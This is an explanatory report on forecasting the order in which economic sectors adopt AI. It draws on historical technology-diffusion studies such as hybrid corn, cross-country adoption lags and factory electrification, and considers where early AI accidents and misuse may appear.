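# Which economic sectors will absorb advanced AI first: forecasts from past technology adoption, and where early accidents and misuse appear

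## What a forecast of AI adoption by sector has to predict

A forecast of AI adoption by sector estimates when, how widely and how deeply each sector of an economy will use artificial intelligence. Official statistics define the sectors. The US system numbers them, with 51 for information (including software, telecommunications and publishing), 52 for finance and insurance, and 54 for professional, scientific and technical services. It classifies workplaces rather than jobs, so a programmer employed by a hospital counts under health care.

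Economists commonly class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing. Many sectors can use such a technology, but they benefit only after further inventions and a good deal of reorganisation. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts that factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Each sector has to reorganise in its own way, so sectors adopt the technology at different times even when it is available to all of them.

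The order in which sectors adopt AI matters to regulators, who often work sector by sector and have to decide where to put their staff, and to insurers, who have to price cover for AI failures in trades where few have happened yet. It also matters to safety researchers. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that knowing which of AI's large effects will come first would guide action at least as well as knowing when AI will reach a given level of ability, and that people have given the question far less attention. Early changes affect who holds power and what tools are available when later ones arrive. For instance, if AI spreads through the economy before extremely capable systems exist, companies and governments get some practice in handling it. The essay gives a reason to rank sectors but does not rank them, because it compares broad kinds of change (economic,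 scientific, political).

### First use, share of users, depth of use

"Adoption" can mean the date a technology is first used, the share of firms or workers that use it at all (which economists call the extensive margin), or how much those adopters do with it (the intensive margin). Absorption, meaning use deep enough to change how a sector does its work, depends mainly on the intensive margin.

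Manufacturing's rank depends on whether adoption is measured by the share of firms using AI, how intensively they use it, or how fast use is growing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a Census Bureau survey, reports that a much smaller share of American firms use AI in manufacturing than in information, professional services or finance. Yet among OpenAI's business customers, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks manufacturing first of all industries for intensity of ChatGPT use. It ranks manufacturing at or near the bottom for intensity of use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other long jobs, and of the API, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. In the survey of workers charted in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), finance and professional services had the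 highest use of the five large sectors shown, and manufacturing had the fastest growth.

These results are compatible. OpenAI's customers have already chosen to buy, so the manufacturers among them are not typical, and fast growth is easier from a low base. But a forecast that "manufacturing will adopt late" could be right about the share of firms and wrong about what happens inside the firms that have started using AI.

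Even the share using AI depends on how it is measured. In the Census figures, it nearly doubles when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Some employees use AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it, and some firms adopt it for a business function without their workers using it in their own tasks. It is even harder to tell from a count of adopters how heavily they use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms were using AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

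Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe American workers' use as "widespread but shallow". The share of workers using generative AI exceeds 20% in four out of five detailed occupations but exceeds 70% in only one out of six. Their data also fit a pattern in which people learn the tool on one task and then use it for others, which would mean that use deepens some time after it spreads. Use is still both spreading and deepening. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, attribute the growth of ChatGPT's enterprise version partly to new firms and partly to heavier use by firms that already had it.

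### The logistic curve

Economists usually describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, and the standard starting point is a study of maize seed. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, wanted to know why farmers in some American states had switched to hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, so much sooner than farmers elsewhere. To the percentage of corn acreage under hybrids in 31 states, and in 132 smaller districts, he fitted the logistic function. In a slightly rearranged form it reads:

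$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - m)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share at time $t$, the ceiling $K$ is the share at which the spread stops, $b$ is the speed, and the midpoint $m$ is the date at which the share reaches half its ceiling. The share grows at the rate $bP(1 - P/K)$. Growth is slow at the start because there are few existing users ($P$ is small) and slow at the end because few people are left to convert ($1 - P/K$ is small), so the curve is S-shaped.

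At speed $b$, adoption takes about $4/b$ years to rise from 12% to 88% of its ceiling. Iowa's farmers planted hybrid seed on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940. If the ceiling was close to 100%, the speed was about 1 and the midpoint came around the end of 1937. Parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10% until after 1948. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the share levelled off between 30% and 60%.

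Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained all three differences largely by profit. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by some 15 to 20% almost everywhere, so farmers gained the most bushels where yields were already high, and there they switched faster and more completely. The starting date, which he set at the year an area reached 10% adoption, depended on the seed companies' profit. Breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each locality, and the companies went first to the places with the biggest market. Similarly, a sector may adopt AI late because its firms hesitate or because nobody has yet built a product that suits it, and those two cases call for different forecasts.

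The early phase of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. Griliches had data running most of the way up the curve, and he still set the ceilings by eye, trying values on graph paper until the points fell on a straight line. A forecaster of AI has data only from the beginning. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) treats American firms' uptake as the early phase of an S-curve, which is plausible but doesn't settle how high adoption will go. Two curves with a speed of 0.5, one with a ceiling of 40% and the other with a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint 1.4 years later, stay within one percentage point of each other until the lower one passes 8%. By then a sector might have been using AI for years, and its data would fit either curve about equally well.

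The ceiling also moves. Griliches expected it to rise as better hybrids came out, and AI models improve much faster than seed. Finally, the curve describes the share that has adopted a technology, not how much each adopter uses it. Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, note that the spread no longer follows a logistic path when they count how many units each adopter uses, and not merely who has adopted. (They also use "extensive margin" for the delay before a technology reaches a country, so figures under that name do not always measure the same thing.) Depth of use varied with corn too, since almost no farmer planted his whole acreage with hybrids the first time he tried them.

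### Chat assistants and agents

"Advanced AI" here means systems that carry out whole tasks, and most of the adoption figures above do not measure the use of such systems. A chat assistant answers a question, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent receives a goal and software tools, and it can find and edit files, run programs and operate websites over many steps, with or without somebody watching. Both may use the same underlying model.

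By June 2026, Codex generated 64% of the tokens (fragments of words) that Codex and ChatGPT together produced for OpenAI's enterprise customers. That figure overstates how much work has shifted to Codex, because a long multi-step job uses far more tokens than a conversation. Still, a forecast based only on chat use would miss most of the computing these customers now buy.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures delegation directly, using the configurations that people write for AI agents and share on the code-sharing site GitHub. Unlike chat logs, which show only that a worker used AI, these configurations show that someone handed over a task. But people who publish on GitHub tend to be comfortable with software, so the method probably undercounts delegation in other occupations.

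*The Delegation Divide* (2026) instead estimates how much work could be handed over to agents. Using language models as judges, it finds that agents could do at least part of the tasks that fill 35.2% of the world's working time, but could completely take over tasks that fill only 2.5%. The tasks they could take over completely are mostly short, at around twelve minutes of human work. By this estimate, the occupations open to agents are largely those that a language model could already speed up. The order in which sectors could adopt AI may therefore change little between chat and agents, although the order in which they actually adopt it can differ a good deal, as manufacturing shows.

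The distinction between chat assistants and agents matters more for predicting accidents than for ranking sectors. A reader can catch a chat assistant's mistake before it does any damage, while an agent can mistakenly delete a file or send a payment before anyone checks.

### The chain of inference and its gaps

Economists have estimated how long past technologies took to reach different countries, and these delays have shortened over time. Countries also differ in productive know-how, which economists try to measure from the products each country exports, using scores such as the Economic Complexity Index. If sectors behave like countries, know-how should also predict which sectors take up AI first and how fast. If harm occurs where AI is used, early accidents and misuse should appear in those same sectors.

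Patterns of adoption across countries are weak evidence for how adoption will vary across sectors. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries, but it gives estimates by country and by technology, not by sector. The causes of adoption may also differ between the two levels, as Griliches found when he studied hybrid corn. Sociologists had used education, personality and social standing to explain which individual farmers switched first, but the similar measures he tried, such as indexes of living standards, failed to explain why some states switched faster than others. He suspected that personal differences averaged out across a region, so that profit explained the differences between regions.

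A forecast that infers AI adoption by sector from differences between countries may reverse cause and effect. *The Delegation Divide* attributes the lower delegability of work in poorer countries to their mix of jobs, with more people doing physical work that software cannot do, rather than to differences in the tasks themselves. If that is right, differences between sectors explain the differences between countries.

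The most disputed step is deciding whether past technologies are a guide to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think they are. They argue that people, firms and institutions can change only so fast, that safety requirements slow adoption further where errors could do serious harm, and that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing case as well, in which AI, unlike earlier technologies, could speed up its own adoption by writing the connecting software, rewriting procedures and training staff, and each round of automation would speed up the next.

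The early data do not settle which view is right. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found AI use concentrated in a few regions and a few tasks, much as with twentieth-century technologies, but on a shorter timescale. Those who expect slow change reply that the comparison should use deep integration rather than sign-ups. The two sides mainly disagree about what holds a given sector back. AI agents can plausibly remove a shortage of programmers, but they can do much less about licensing rules, legal liability or a factory's twenty-year-old machines. Sectors face different obstacles, so self-accelerating AI might change the order of adoption as well as its dates.

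The last step, from adoption to harm, requires estimating the harm per use as well as the amount of use. A sector's total harm is the product of the two, and adoption data measure only the amount of use. A sector with a tenth of another's use but twenty times the harm per use has twice the total harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of slow, safety-critical uptake is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

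Records of harm are also distorted, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, compares an index of AI use with an index of AI incidents and finds that use is rising much faster, a result that holds under many changes of method. However, its incident index combines actual harms, foiled attempts at misuse and lawsuits. Insurers can infer that harm per use is probably falling, but not by how much or in which sector.

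Company disclosures are no better a substitute. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examined 2025 annual reports from operators of critical infrastructure. In data infrastructure, 55% of reports mentioned adopting AI, a middling figure, yet that sector mentioned AI as a risk less often than any other. Energy companies were low on both measures. It is unclear from the reports whether data-infrastructure firms face less risk or just write about it less.

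No published study appears to use the speed at which past technologies spread to predict the order in which sectors will adopt AI, and then use that order to predict where early harm will occur. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a limited number of formal or quantitative models of how AI spreads, and its examples are narrow, covering patents, a single American university, one financial company, and some 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. *AI as Normal Technology* still comes closest to a complete argument, going from the history of electricity and computing to accidents and misuse. It predicts that sectors will feel AI's effects on different timescales, but it does not put the sectors in order or estimate a delay for any of them.

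## How long past technologies took to reach different countries

The best long-run evidence on how technologies spread compares countries, and most of it comes from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT), which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compiled. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes it as covering over 100 technologies in more than 150 countries since 1800. For a given country and year, it typically records a quantity, such as tractors in use, tonnes of steel from a type of furnace, or kilowatt-hours of electricity. It has few shares of the kind Griliches plotted for hybrid corn, because computing a share takes surveys of individual farms or firms. It also has no arrival dates, so economists have to infer them from how the quantity grew afterwards.

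### Inferring an arrival date from a growth curve

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) developed a way to separate how late a technology reached a country from how heavily the country used it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017; journal version 2018) extended the method. Both papers start from a pattern in the data. If one plots the logarithm of telephone lines relative to GDP over time for several countries, the lines look like copies of a single curve. Some copies sit further to the right because telephones arrived later, and this shift is the adoption lag. Some sit lower because the country used fewer telephones for the size of its economy, even long after they arrived, and this shift is the shortfall in intensity of use.

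The common curve is steep at first and then flattens. In the economists' model, a technology is a long series of versions, each a little better than the one before. A country that has only just begun to use the technology has few versions, so every new one adds a lot. After several decades one more version adds little, and use grows at a steady rate. In simple form, the equation is:

$$\ln q_t = a + b\,t + k\,\ln(t - v - D)$$

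Here $q_t$ is the quantity in use in year $t$, adjusted for the size and income of the economy, $v$ is the year of invention, and $D$ is the adoption lag. The number of years since the technology arrived is therefore $t - v - D$. The steady trend $b$ and the curvature $k$ are the same in every country, while the height $a$ and the lag $D$ vary.

The growth rate of use is then $b + k/(t - v - D)$, which depends on the lag but not on the height. With Comin and Mestieri's average estimates, $k$ is near 1. Suppose a technology is 60 years old. If its use in a country grows five percentage points a year faster than the common trend, the country has had it for about 20 years ($1/0.05$), so the lag is about 40 years. If use grows only two points faster, the country has had it for about 50 years, so the lag is about 10 years.

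A 2008 draft of the article, Comin and Hobijn (2008), illustrates the method with steam and motor ships, which the economists date from an American patent of 1788. The curves imply that these ships reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Although the ships reached Japan later than Argentina, Japan had more shipping for much of the period, after adjusting for the two countries' economies. The method can separate arrival time from the amount of shipping because it estimates the lag from the bend in the curve, regardless of the curve's height.

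Comin and Hobijn first estimated $b$ and $k$ by fitting the equation to American data alone, because they judged those data the most reliable and the American economy the closest to their model's assumption of well-functioning markets. They then kept $b$ and $k$ fixed and estimated $a$ and $D$ for every other country. Comin and Mestieri estimated $b$ and $k$ from the United States, Britain and France together, then fitted all countries and technologies at once, with separate allowances for each decade in Western and non-Western countries. They measured intensity by comparing each country's height with the Western average, after removing the part of the gap that late arrival had caused.

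The obvious weak point is the assumption that every country's curve has the same curvature. Comin and Mestieri tested it by letting the curvature vary, and in 94% of cases they could not reject the common value. The lags estimated with common and varying curvature had a correlation above 0.9. But the two concede that they cannot rule out a hidden influence on use that follows the same curve. If something else slows a technology's growth in one country, the technology will appear to have arrived there earlier than it did.

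The method also fails fairly often. The economists discard an estimate if it is too imprecise or if it places a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention (Comin and Mestieri's margin varies with the age of the technology). Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of 1,278 estimates in the draft and gave three reasons for the implausible ones. Some countries' data were too noisy to show a bend in the curve. In other countries, including some in Africa that went through decolonisation or civil war, use accelerated when the model required it to slow. Other countries' records began so long after the technology arrived that the curve was already flat. Comin and Hobijn suspected that the remaining estimates make poor countries look quicker to adopt technologies than they were, because the discarded ones tend to be for old technologies, which spread slowly.

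### Lags converged while intensity diverged

The published article by Comin and Hobijn covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average adoption lag of 45 years. The distribution has a long tail, and in the draft the mean was 47 years and the median 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

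A ranking of countries by how quickly they adopted technology in one era was an unreliable guide to the next. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often had longer lags than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies from before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did, and their incomes rose rapidly over the same period. Sub-Saharan Africa received the telegraph 30 years later than the average country, but it was only a year or two behind for the newest technologies in the sample.

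Comin and Mestieri extended the sample to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, ranging from 6 years for the internet to 130 for mechanical spinning spindles. Their fitted lines give a lag of 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820. For one invented in 1983, the gap in arrival dates had almost closed, with lags of 11 and 14 years.

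The gap in intensity widened over the same period. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend puts intensity in non-Western countries at about 55% of the Western level for an invention of 1820 and about 24% for one of 1983. In their growth model, the trends in lags and intensity together widened the income gap between Western and other countries 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, while the actual gap widened 3.9-fold. Lags explained about half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity explained the divergence in the twentieth. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. These simulated results depend on the growth model, but they are a good reason not to treat a short lag as a sign of a large economic effect.

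Whether countries' use of technology diverged also depends on how it is measured. In *Technology and Development*, Kenny and Yang (2022) updated CHAT and compared use per person, whereas Comin and Mestieri had adjusted for income. They separated technologies that people consume directly, such as telephones and vaccines, from those that producers use, such as fertiliser and electricity (most of which goes to industry, farms and offices). Almost nobody had a mobile phone subscription in 1980, but by 2020 the poorest fifth of countries had 64% as many per person as the richest fifth. For fertiliser per hectare, the ratio rose only from 2% in 1960 to 7% in 2020. For electricity consumption per person, it fell slightly, from 2.7% in 1970 to 2.5% in 2010. Kenny and Yang conclude that consumption technologies converged strongly and production technologies only partly.

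AI is a consumption technology when a person asks a chatbot for a recipe and a production technology when an insurer uses it to process claims. A forecast by sector concerns production, where the historical catch-up between countries has been weaker.

### The 2026 update

The newest estimates are from Fink and colleagues, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They applied Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies, adding three green technologies (electric cars, solar power and wind power) and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). The average lag was 41 years and the median was 36. A tenth of the lags were 7 years or less, and a tenth were 81 or more.

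The average lag varies by technology, from 119 years for steam and motor ships and 117 for spindles to 2 years for 4G. Lags have fallen unevenly over time. Solar power, which the economists date from a silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, has an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telephone's. Wind power, which they date from a Danish turbine of 1978, has an average lag of 23 years.

Fink and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in lags comes from differences between technologies and how much from differences between countries. Technology alone accounts for 58% of the variance, and country alone accounts for 28%. Together they account for 72%, which is less than the sum because the two overlap. Rich countries have data on nearly all the technologies and poor countries on far fewer, so a country's average lag partly reflects which technologies its records include.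 In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the corresponding figures were 66%, 30% and 83%.

The larger share of variation explained by technologies is less useful for a forecast by sector than it first appears. Sectors do use different technologies, but a "technology effect" combines everything that distinguishes one technology from another, including its age, its cost, the infrastructure it needs and the sector that uses it. Invention year alone accounts for 47% of the variation in the logarithm of the lags.

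Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their estimates (1,275 of 2,233), because the rest were implausible or imprecise, compared with about 65% in both earlier studies. The share varied widely by technology. They kept 63 of 64 estimates for personal computers, 49 of 139 for the telephone, and 23 of 110 for 2G. For fertiliser they kept 20 of 117, whereas Comin and Mestieri had kept 92. The two studies' average lags for fertiliser are close, at 48 and 43 years, but their estimates of how intensively it was used differ greatly. Fink and colleagues found that the average country used fertiliser at 95% of the intensity of advanced economies, while Comin and Mestieri found 38% of Western intensity. Such differences have little effect on an average over 31 technologies, but they can distort the average for a sector with only three technologies in the data.

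Another problem is that some estimated lags may reflect when record-keeping began more than when countries adopted the technology. The equation takes the logarithm of the years since arrival, so arrival has to come before the first year of data, and the estimated lag cannot be longer than the gap between the invention and the first record. For several technologies the estimates cluster at that limit. The electric car data start in 2010, 37 years after the 1973 General Motors prototype that Fink and colleagues count as the invention, and the median lag is 37 years, with nine-tenths of countries at 38 or less. The 4G data start in 2012, three years after the launch in Norway, and the median lag is three years. The 2G records start nine years after the launch, and the median lag is nine years. More than half of the tractor estimates are about 69 years, which would mean that tractors reached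 dozens of countries in about 1961. Kenny and Yang's tractor and fertiliser comparisons begin in 1960, so the 1961 date looks much more like the start of a statistical series than a wave of tractor buying.

The figures for mobile networks count the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues report that developing countries' intensity was 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. They read this as leapfrogging, in which countries skip fixed lines and go straight to mobile. Wide coverage in poor countries is an achievement, but it measures access rather than use. The rise in relative intensity after 1990 that the paper reports comes from these three technologies alone. Among the older technologies in the study, intensity in developing countries still diverged from the advanced-economy level, by about 0.3% for each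 later year of invention.

### Extending the trend to AI

Since lags have shortened for two centuries, it is tempting to extend the trend to AI. Fink and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the lags:

$$\ln D = 4.350 - 0.0111\,(v - 1820)$$

The lag for a typical country therefore shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. For a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the formula gives $4.350 - 0.0111 \times 202 = 2.11$, and a lag of $e^{2.11}$, or about 8 years. Fink and colleagues also fitted separate lines to technologies from before and after 1990, and to advanced and developing economies. Applied to 2022, their lines give these lags in years:

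| Technologies in the fit | All countries | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Invented before 1990 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Invented after 1990 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The result depends mostly on which technologies the fit includes. The bottom row uses only 2G, 3G and 4G, weighted equally, so its line for all countries effectively runs through three points. Two of those points are where the data begin. The figure for advanced economies uses just 12 estimates, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it. All the lines also leave out the fastest arrivals, 38 of the 1,275 estimates, because their lags are zero or less and have no logarithm.

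In the top row, developing economies started with much longer lags, but their lags fell faster, at 1.2% a year against 0.7%, so the two lines meet at inventions of about 1980, with a lag of about 13 years. For later inventions, the formulas imply that developing economies adopt first, with a lag of 8 years against 10 in rich countries for a technology invented in 2022. Nothing in the record supports a general reversal of this kind, and the lines are not valid that far out. Comin and Mestieri's lines, which use 25 of the same technologies, give 8 years for Western countries and 9 for the rest, and do not cross until later this century. Which group comes first depends on small differences in slope that the data can hardly settle.

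Extrapolating the lags themselves in a straight line is no more accurate. Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Starting from the internet's 6-year lag, that pace would bring the lag to zero for inventions of the late 1990s, yet 3G, which a Japanese operator launched in 2001, had an average lag of 7 years. Comin and Hobijn noted at the time that the trend could not continue forever.

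How long AI appears to take to reach different countries also depends on when it is considered to have been invented. CHAT has no single rule for dating inventions. It dates the car from 1885, when Gottlieb Daimler built a vehicle with an internal combustion engine, the mobile phone from the first call on a portable handset in 1973, and the internet from the introduction of its communication protocol in 1983. Fink and colleagues date each mobile network from its public launch. A launch comes years after a prototype, so a technology dated from its launch will appear to spread faster. Mobile phones, dated from the first call, have an average lag of 14 years, while 2G, dated from its launch, has a lag of 8. The datasets also divide technologies inconsistently. Cars count as one technology from 1885 to the present, while each generation of mobile network gets a new date.

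The lag between AI's invention and its arrival in different countries depends on which invention date is used. Generative AI (systems that write text or make images) reached nearly every country in late 2022. By analogy with Daimler's car, AI might date from the 1950s, when researchers wrote the first programs called AI, which makes the lag more than 60 years. It might also date from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which makes the lag about five years. By analogy with 4G, it would date from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which makes the lag roughly zero, and every later generation of models could have its own date. AI agents came later than chat assistants, so a forecast that treats them as a separate technology needs another starting date.

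### Why invention dates confound a sector ranking

The table below groups the technologies in these studies by the sector that uses them and gives the average lags from Fink and colleagues. The last column shows the lags that their trend line for all countries predicts for the same technologies, based only on invention dates.

| Sector | Technologies | Invented | Average lag (years) | Lag from invention dates alone |
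|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Kidney transplants, liver transplants, heart surgery | 1954–1968 | 15 | 16 |
| Communications | Telegraph, mail, telephone, mobile phones, internet, 2G, 3G, 4G | 1835–2009 | 24 | 28 |
| Steel | Three successive types of furnace | 1855–1950 | 43 | 33 |
| Farming | Tractors, fertiliser, harvesters | 1892–1912 | 49 | 30 |
| Transport | Ships, rail, cars, trucks, aircraft, electric cars | 1788–1973 | 57 | 51 |

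Medicine has the shortest average lag and transport the longest, but the technologies' dates alone produce almost the same order of sectors, with only farming and steel changing places. Medicine looks fast because all three of its technologies date from after 1950, and transport looks slow because its list begins with steamships. The averages are therefore weak evidence that hospitals will adopt AI before steelworks. The trend line predicts a typical lag, which tends to be somewhat below the average, so small shortfalls in the last column mean little.

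Differences in adoption lag within a single sector are larger than most differences between sectors. Steel furnaces all made much the same product, but the average lag was 66 years for Bessemer and open-hearth furnaces (from 1855), 48 years for the electric arc furnace (from 1907), and 14 years for the oxygen furnace (from 1950).

Farming fits the trend worst, with an average lag 19 years longer than the invention dates of its technologies would suggest. Adoption might really be slower there, since farms are small and scattered and machines have to suit local crops. But the tractor and fertiliser estimates bunch around 1961, and the harvester estimates go no later than that year, so late record-keeping could explain much of the excess.

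The three medical technologies have usable estimates for only 16 to 24 countries each. Most of those estimates are probably for the study's 17 advanced economies, which have data on nearly all 31 technologies. Tractors have estimates for 86 countries, many of them poor. Part of the gap between medicine and farming therefore comes from comparing richer countries with poorer ones.

Comparing technologies of the same age removes the effect of invention date, though it leaves very few cases. The first successful kidney transplant and the Bell Labs solar cell date from the same year, but the average lag is 14 years for transplants and 56 for solar power. A transplant needs skilled surgeons and an existing hospital, while solar power stayed expensive for decades and had to compete with power stations already in place. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the same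 estimates, attributes such differences to how easily a technology comes in small units, how much capital and infrastructure it needs, and how governments regulate it. These traits might help to rank AI products, but they do not correspond neatly to sectors.

The sample also has no technology specific to finance, law, education or retail, the sectors that matter most in current forecasts of AI. CHAT contains figures on cash machines and card payments, some of which Kenny and Yang extended, but none of these studies estimated lags for either technology. Personal computers and electricity spread through every sector, and national totals cannot show which sectors adopted them first. Industry-level histories can provide better evidence on this.

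### When arrival takes days

According to WIPO, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for over 70% of worldwide ChatGPT traffic at launch and about 25% a month later. ChatGPT spread faster largely because people could reach it through the existing internet, whereas telephones needed wires and electric cars need charging stations.

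Measured by arrival date, the lag for generative AI is close to zero, so the trend line can no longer help predict it. An average lag of 8 years, or even 1.6, is already too long. Arrival dates also differ little between sectors, since a bank clerk and a bricklayer with internet connections could both have opened ChatGPT on the same afternoon.

Products that must be built or approved for a particular sector can take longer to arrive. WIPO notes that a genetically modified crop takes 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval. It also notes that South African farmers took five years to plant 80% of their cotton area with modified varieties, partly because of streamlined approval, while American farmers took about ten. An AI system that diagnoses patients or controls an aircraft may also arrive late, and on a different date in each country. For the general-purpose assistants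 that most people now use, the remaining differences between countries are in how many people use them and how much.

Countries can differ widely in how much they use a technology even when it reaches them quickly. In Fink and colleagues' estimates, the internet had an average lag of only 6 years, but the average country used it at about 44% of the advanced economies' intensity. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the use of a typical technology varied about five times as much across countries as income did, and that countries that led in one technology tended to lead in others. Countries' use of a typical technology did converge, at about 4% a year. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's finding that the gap was wider for newer technologies, because a late starter catches up as the effect of its delay wears off but can still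 settle at a lower level of use.

The usage lag would carry over to AI better than the adoption lag. It is the number of years since the leading country had the level of use that another country has now. Vietnam in 1994 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, so its usage lag was 14 years. The measure also works for sectors. Existing business surveys would be enough to show how many months ago the information sector had the share of firms using AI that construction has today. That lag would predict construction's future only if construction is following the same path as the information sector, further back. Corn farmers in the dry western parts of Kansas were not following the same path as those in Iowa.

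## Which industries adopted past technologies first

The evidence on whether sectors adopt successive technologies in a similar order comes from studies of industries within one country, usually the United States. Some of these studies explain why one innovation spreads through an industry faster than another. Fewer show whether the industries that led in adopting one technology also led with the next.

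### Profit and the cost of investment

In *Technical change and the rate of imitation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1961) traced how quickly firms followed the first user of each of twelve innovations in four industries (coal mining, steel, brewing and railways), roughly as Griliches had done for farmers.

His model starts from the holdouts, the firms that have not yet adopted. In each period some share of them gives in, and he assumed that this share depends on three things:

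$$\frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{n - m_t} = f\left(\frac{m_t}{n},\ \pi,\ S\right)$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of firms using the innovation at time $t$, $n$ is the number that could use it, $\pi$ is how profitable it is, and $S$ is how much capital it takes to install. Mansfield replaced the unknown function $f$ with a short polynomial. The number of users then follows the same logistic curve that Griliches used, with a speed that depends on $\pi$ and $S$. If one firm in fifty has adopted and the speed is 0.5 per year, half will have adopted about eight years later.

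Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* reports Mansfield's finding that an important innovation took five to ten years on average, and often longer, to reach half of the firms in an industry. Profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in speed between innovations. Mansfield also tested the durability of the old equipment, the growth of the adopting firms and the phase of the business cycle, but none of them improved the explanation.

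Nine-tenths is a very good fit, but to only twelve cases. Mansfield also chose innovations that had proved important, so the average leaves out those that failed. A forecaster would also need to know $\pi$ and $S$ in advance, and Metcalfe points out that neither stays fixed. Suppliers improve the product as it spreads, its price changes with their capacity to make it, and the old technology improves too, as sailing ships did when they faced competition from steamships. The speed of adoption can therefore change along the way, and the resulting curve need not be logistic.

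Mansfield's study also covers only about three innovations per industry, too few to rank industries. It suggests that adoption speed depends less on the industry than on the payoff from the particular product. This is consistent with the cross-country data, in which adoption lags differ widely between successive types of steel furnace.

Mansfield also distinguished a firm's first use of a technology from its full conversion. In a random sample of 30 American railways, more than 70% took over eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives, and a tenth took over 14. A count of adopters can therefore make an industry look fully converted while most of its work is still done the old way.

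### Why factories took forty years to electrify

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David answered that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison's company opened a large central power station in New York in 1882, but American manufacturers saw little benefit until the 1920s.

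*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many early adopters of electricity, including textile mills, replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. "Group drive" came next, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Owners could remove the shafts and belts entirely only with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor.

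That last step produced most of the gain, and energy savings were the smaller part of it. Without heavy shafting overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and backtracked less. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

Few owners wanted to pay for this while their old plants still worked. David and Wright regard the unprofitability of replacing serviceable water- and steam-powered factories as the main reason for the delay. Supply mattered too. Electricity rates fell substantially in real terms only after about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities under state regulation replaced a patchwork of municipal ones and large power stations overtook the generators that factories ran for themselves. Electricity supplied just over 50% of manufacturing power in 1919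 and nearly 80% in 1929. (Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, quotes a lower path, from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929. That series probably counts only electricity that factories bought.)

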